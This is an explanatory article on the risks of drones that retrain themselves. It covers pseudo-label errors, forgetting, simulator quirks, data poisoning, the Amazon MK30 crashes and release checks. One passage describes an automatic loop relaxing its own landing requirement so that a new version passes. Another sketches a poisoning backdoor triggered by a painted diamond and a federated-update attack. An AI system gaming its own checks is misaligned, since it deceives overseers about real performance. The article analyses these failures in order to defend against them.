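| Retrained | 12 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The retrained version is clearly harder to break, but a developer who ran only the second search would have concluded that it no longer fails. The developer still needs a random sample of ordinary flights to estimate the failure rate in normal use, and that sample must be new if an earlier one was used to choose training data or to pick the best of several rounds. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of best rounds, which they selected using the test results.

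## What goes wrong when a system retrains itself unchecked

In the examples so far, a developer examined each retrained version before it flew. A system retrains itself unchecked if it gathers data in service, labels them, retrains and installs the new version without anyone reviewing the labels or the result. An error in one version can then affect the data and labels the next version learns from.

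### How close fielded drones come in 2026

Armed forces have a strong reason to retrain their systems quickly, because their opponents keep changing equipment and tactics. In July, *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reported that militaries were increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. They also have more data to learn from, since Ukraine offers allies and companies constantly updated datasets with millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that British companies gained access in September.

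Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership between the suppliers AI Verse and Scaleout. AI Verse renders labelled images to train the first version of a model. Scaleout updates the model after deployment by federated learning, in which each site trains on its own footage and shares only the resulting changes to the model's parameters.

In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive describes a retraining process that people supervise. Small drones typically only run the model in flight, and retraining happens on the ground. Software selects the images most likely to improve the model, and a person labels them. The new version is then tested on a benchmark and can run beside the current one before an operator approves it.

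This is a vendor's account of its own product, and armed forces do not publish everything they do. On this evidence, the suppliers have automated much of the data selection and retraining, but people still label the images and approve the release.

In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) expect that people will eventually have to give up this role, arguing that systems are becoming too complex for people to manage every change. They propose a system that detects conditions outside its ODD, moves to a safe state and then modifies itself until it covers them. They call parts of this design speculative.

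### Labels that repeat the model's errors

A pseudo-label is a label produced by a learned model. For example, a drone's network might assign each possible overhead wire a probability of being a wire. The pseudo-label is "wire" if that probability is above 50% and "background" otherwise. A real wire with a probability of 40% therefore enters the training set as background, so retraining pushes its probability towards zero, and more footage of the same kind reinforces the mistake.

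Pseudo-labels can still improve a network if most of its labels for similar objects are right. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 similar-looking wires. If the retrained network cannot distinguish the 20 missed wires from the others, it learns that about 80% of such objects are wires, so it detects all 100. If the old network found only 40, the retrained one learns that about 40% are wires and detects none.

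Both effects can occur in the same round:

| Wires | Found by the first network | Found after retraining on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| 900 thick wires | 810 | 900 |
| 100 thin wires | 40 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 900 (90%) |

The overall score improves even though the drone no longer detects any thin wires. The change is rarely this complete, because real networks can usually tell some of the missed wires from the others.

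The remedy is to label the images with information that the network lacked when it made the mistake. If the drone missed a wire at 40 metres but detected it at 15, a program can mark the wire's position in the earlier images. A second sensor or a person can add labels for wires that the network never detected.

### Five rounds of a wire detector

Suppose the first detector finds 1,000 wires, and each later one trains only on its predecessor's labels and misses a tenth of the wires its predecessor found. The next five detectors would find 900, 810, 729, 656 and 590 wires, and the tenth retrained detector would find about 35% of what the first one found.

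An automatic test might not reveal the decline. If the program scores each detector against its predecessor's labels, every version finds 90% of the labelled wires, so the score stays the same.

The decline is this steep only if each round discards all earlier labels and each detector misses a new tenth of the wires without finding any that an earlier one missed. In the example of thick and thin wires, the loss would stop after one round. If every version trained on the complete original labels, each would find about 900 wires, however many rounds there were.

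Fresh labels on real images limit the decline. Let *h* be the share of images that a person labels completely in each round, and *rₙ* the share of the 1,000 wires that the detector finds after round *n*. The training labels for the next round contain a share *h* + (1 − *h*)*rₙ* of the wires, and the next detector again misses a tenth of those:

*rₙ₊₁* = 0.9 × (*h* + (1 − *h*)*rₙ*)

| Images with fresh labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
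|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 83% | 78% | 74% | 71% | 64% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% | 83% | 83% | 82% | 82% |

The person must search the whole image for wires, because checking only the proposed boxes, as in the study by Panev and colleagues, would leave every missed wire unlabelled. The person should also label some images chosen at random. TechRadar reports that Scaleout's software looks for uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects and changed conditions, but a wire that the network confidently classifies as background may fit none of these descriptions.

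Wires are a hazard for delivery drones. Amazon's MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A year later, an MK30 in Michigan struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage during takeoff and became entangled in power lines, according to *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026). These accidents show what can happen when a drone fails to detect a wire, but they are not evidence about self-training.

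### Forgetting rare conditions

A network uses many of the same parameters in all conditions. If the new training images show only fog, training does not penalise a change that improves performance in fog but ruins it in snow. Engineers call this loss of performance catastrophic forgetting. Retraining caused milder losses in TaxiNet and in two of the robot-arm networks that He and colleagues tested.

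An automatic retraining loop can also delete its training data on rare conditions. Suppose the training set holds 20,000 images, 40 of them taken in snow. Each round replaces a random half of the images with recent ones, and it does not snow again. On average, the number of snow images falls to 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over five rounds. By the next winter, several versions of the network in a row may have been trained on almost no snow images.

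The usual remedy is to include old images in every retraining round and reserve a fixed number of places in the training set for each rare condition. This helps only if the network can learn the old and new conditions together, so the developer still has to test both. Weyns and Andersson write the extended ODD as the union of the old ODD and the new part. A developer can extend the declared ODD this way, but the operating envelope grows with it only if the retrained system still works wherever it did before.

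### Learning the simulator's quirks

A loop that trains and tests in the same simulator rewards behaviour that works only there. For example, an automatic test in the *SkyDreamer* simulator would have passed the motor commands that burn out real motors.

In the earlier hypothetical comparison of 100 paired flights, the simulator predicted 20 failures and missed six real ones. If the loop trains on all 20 simulated failures and eliminates them, the simulator produces no more failures in these scenarios, but the real drone still fails in at least six. Further rounds in the same simulator have nothing to correct because it cannot reproduce the remaining failures.

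More accurate rendering can reduce this problem. AI Verse imitates lens distortion, motion blur and the scattering of light in air, and argues that this closes the gap between synthetic and real images. Defence Blog notes that nobody has independently verified the improvements claimed for its use in Ukraine. A developer can check such a claim by scoring each retrained version on real images as well as simulated ones. If the simulated score rises but the real one does not, the developer should stop retraining.

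### Missing data from conditions the drone avoids

A drone that aborts risky landings collects little data in the conditions where it most needs more. Suppose the hypothetical delivery drone makes 10,000 deliveries, 200 of them in low sun and fog, and its runtime monitor aborts 90% of the landings in those conditions. Only 20 landings then supply images from the last few metres. Low sun and fog occur together in 2% of deliveries but in only about 0.2% of completed landings. If the retrained network performs worse in those conditions and the monitor aborts 95% of the landings, the next round of retraining will have images from only ten.

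Counting each of the 20 landings ten times would restore the right proportion but add no new information. The drone also probably completed these landings in the thinnest fog, so they do not represent those it aborted. If it aborted every landing, this correction would be impossible because there would be no completed landings to count.

The developer can keep the images from each aborted descent up to the point where the drone turned away. Someone has to collect images of the last few metres separately, with a camera on a pole or a supervised test flight. The training records should also list all the conditions the drone encountered, including those in which it collected no usable images, so that gaps in the data are visible.

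### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds misleading examples to the training data. An attacker could paint a small yellow diamond on several landing pads and arrange for images with the diamond to be labeled "pad clear" even when a person is standing on the pad. The network might still behave normally on images without the diamond, so a test set without diamonds would not reveal the problem.

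In federated learning, the server receives parameter changes instead of images, so a reviewer at the server cannot inspect the examples behind them. Suppose the server averages changes to one parameter from 20 sites. Nineteen honest sites send +0.10 and one compromised site sends −4.00. The average is −0.105, so the compromised site has reversed the direction of the update. The median would still be +0.10. Limiting every change to between −0.20 and +0.20 before averaging would give +0.085.

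Neither method stops an attacker who controls most of the sites or makes only small changes over many rounds. Scaleout's chief executive acknowledges in TechRadar that the shared updates need to be secured, validated and audited. Each site should therefore record where its images came from and who labelled them, and people should check a random sample.

In war, the opponent also controls part of what the cameras record. Software that selects unfamiliar objects for training could favour decoys, and the same decoys may fool the person who labels the images.

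### A requirement relaxed to match the model

An automatic retraining loop needs a test of whether a new version is good enough. If the loop can also change the test, relaxing the requirement may be easier than improving the drone. Suppose 920 of 1,000 landings end within 0.5 metres of the pad's centre and 970 end within 0.7 metres. Changing the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 metres raises the success rate from 92% to 97%, even though the drone lands no more accurately.

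People can make the same mistake under pressure to release a version on time. But a requirement can also be too strict, like the 1.5-metre clearance rule for courtyard landings. The reason for changing a requirement should therefore come from the drone's use, such as the size of the pads or the distance to nearby walls, not from the latest test results. Someone who is not responsible for the model should approve the change, and the developer should report the results under both the old and new limits.

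Weyns and Andersson use the desired ODD to decide when their self-modifying system should stop. This would guard against a relaxed requirement only if the system could not edit the desired ODD.

### The MK30 crashes of 16 December 2024

Two Amazon drones crashed on the same morning after a software update. The update was ordinary engineering work, not self-retraining, but the case shows how a change can remove conditions from a drone's operating envelope.

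The crashes happened at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025, reprinted from Bloomberg), the first MK30 had delivered a package to a dummy house and returned to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). The software had registered both drones as landed because of false readings from the lidar sensors, which measure height above the ground. The update had made these sensors more sensitive (DroneDJ, 2025).

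In accident record WPR25LA063, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this record.

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The role of the software update is therefore better established than that of rain.

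The earlier MK27 model also had two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushed in at touchdown. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. The two switches would have overridden a false lidar reading in mid-air. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. She said Amazon now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. Amazon did not describe how these systems work, so outsiders cannot compare them with the old voting system.

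Both drones were test aircraft, and test flights are meant to find faults. But the older software's successful flights offered no assurance about the new lidar settings. Later claims about the MK30 have the same problem. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon evaluated its subsequent improvements over more than 5,000 test flights. Amazon's own account, written while it was still making those improvements, gives 5,166 as the test programme's total to date. Many of those flights probably used earlier software, so they are weaker evidence about the version that returned to service.

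### A release check, step by step

The following check applies whether people or an automatic loop produced the new version. The numbers are invented.

1. Test the new version on a frozen set of real images with labels that people have checked. The training program must have no access to this set. Even then, repeated use weakens it. If a developer compares 20 versions that each truly find 90% of wires, the best score on a test with 400 wires will be about 93% by luck alone. A second sealed set, used only for the final candidate, avoids this.

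2. Count the regressions, the cases that the old version handled and the new one fails. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 1,000 cases, and the new one fixes 40 of these but fails 15 others. The total falls to 35 failures, which is a real improvement. If 12 of the 15 regressions are in snow, however, the developer should not release the version for use in snow. Because flights can vary by chance, the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many apparent regressions occur without any change.

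3. Run a fresh search for failures, without using the old version's results to guide it.

4. Measure the envelope again and update the operating limits and the runtime monitor. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that a substantial change in the conditions a model can handle also requires changes to the system's safety measures. The dispatcher must receive the new limits together with the new software.

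5. Run the new version on real flights without letting it steer, and examine every large disagreement with the current one. This tests perception under real conditions at little risk. It says less about control, because the old version keeps the drone on course. Lee's forest network had also done well until it had to steer. The new version therefore also needs supervised test flights in which it has control.

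6. Release it to a few drones first. Ten drones from a fleet of 200 might make 100 landings a day. If the old version fails once in 2,000 landings and the new one fails once in 100, the ten drones would have about one failure a day instead of one every 20 days. They also have to fly in varied conditions. Amazon discovered that dust could disturb an altitude sensor after it began flying near Phoenix, where there is more dust than at its other sites.

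7. Keep the previous version ready, along with its monitor and operating limits, and test the return to it in advance. The developer should also decide beforehand which events trigger a rollback. The two Pendleton crashes were four minutes apart, and in October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes. A rule that waits for an engineer to review the first accident could therefore be too slow to prevent the second. An unexplained crash should stop further launches automatically.

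These checks also need a record of the models in use. Scaleout's chief executive recommends recording which model ran on each drone, what produced it, what its limits were and who approved it.

### The cost of waiting

A slow check can also cause harm if the update would have prevented accidents. Suppose the 200 drones make 2,000 landings a day and the old version fails once a day. Nine in ten updates halve that rate, but one in ten raises it to 20 failures a day until the operator notices and reverses the update two days later.

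Releasing an update immediately has a 10% chance of causing 38 additional failures, or 3.8 on average. Delaying it has a 90% chance of causing half an additional failure a day, or 0.45 a day on average. A check that catches every bad update therefore prevents more failures than it causes if it takes about eight days or less. If the operator needed ten days to notice a bad update, this limit would be 42 days.

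The operator can often avoid this choice by restricting flights while the check is running. If all the old version's failures occur in low sun and fog, not flying in that combination prevents them immediately. If those conditions affect 2% of deliveries, the operator would forgo 1,200 deliveries during a 30-day check but have no additional failed landings. Ryan and McDermid similarly would retrain only if a gap poses a severe enough risk and no other measure deals with it more effectively.

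An army has less time to check an update if an opponent's new equipment already defeats its drones. But a bad update to an armed drone could cause it to attack the wrong people, and returning to the old version would not undo that. Urgency is a better reason to prepare the test sets, test crews and rollback before an update is needed than to skip the check.

### Rules on models that change in service

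EASA's 2024 machine-learning guidance covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval, not models that continue to learn in service. A developer can still retrain a model on the ground and treat the result as a design change. For certified aircraft, European rules classify a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics and similar properties, and as major otherwise. Retraining a network that steers the aircraft could easily count as a major change, even if only the network's parameters change.

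In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US FAA makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The roadmap is not binding, but the FAA did review the MK30's changed software. It told FLYING that on 12 March 2025 it had approved a test plan that validated the updates, including those to altitude sensing. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* notes that delivery firms were already expanding ahead of the FAA's Part 108 rule when the Michigan crash occurred.

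The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) covers autonomy in weapon systems. It does not prohibit weapons that use machine learning, but it requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, including regression tests of the software to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, including surveillance drones that retrain themselves.

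These rules are easiest to apply when a whole fleet flies one identifiable version. If each of 200 drones retrained itself, there would be 200 versions to test, and each could change again before the tests were finished. Federated learning can produce a single shared model, but a site that adjusts that model to its own footage creates another version, which needs its own check.
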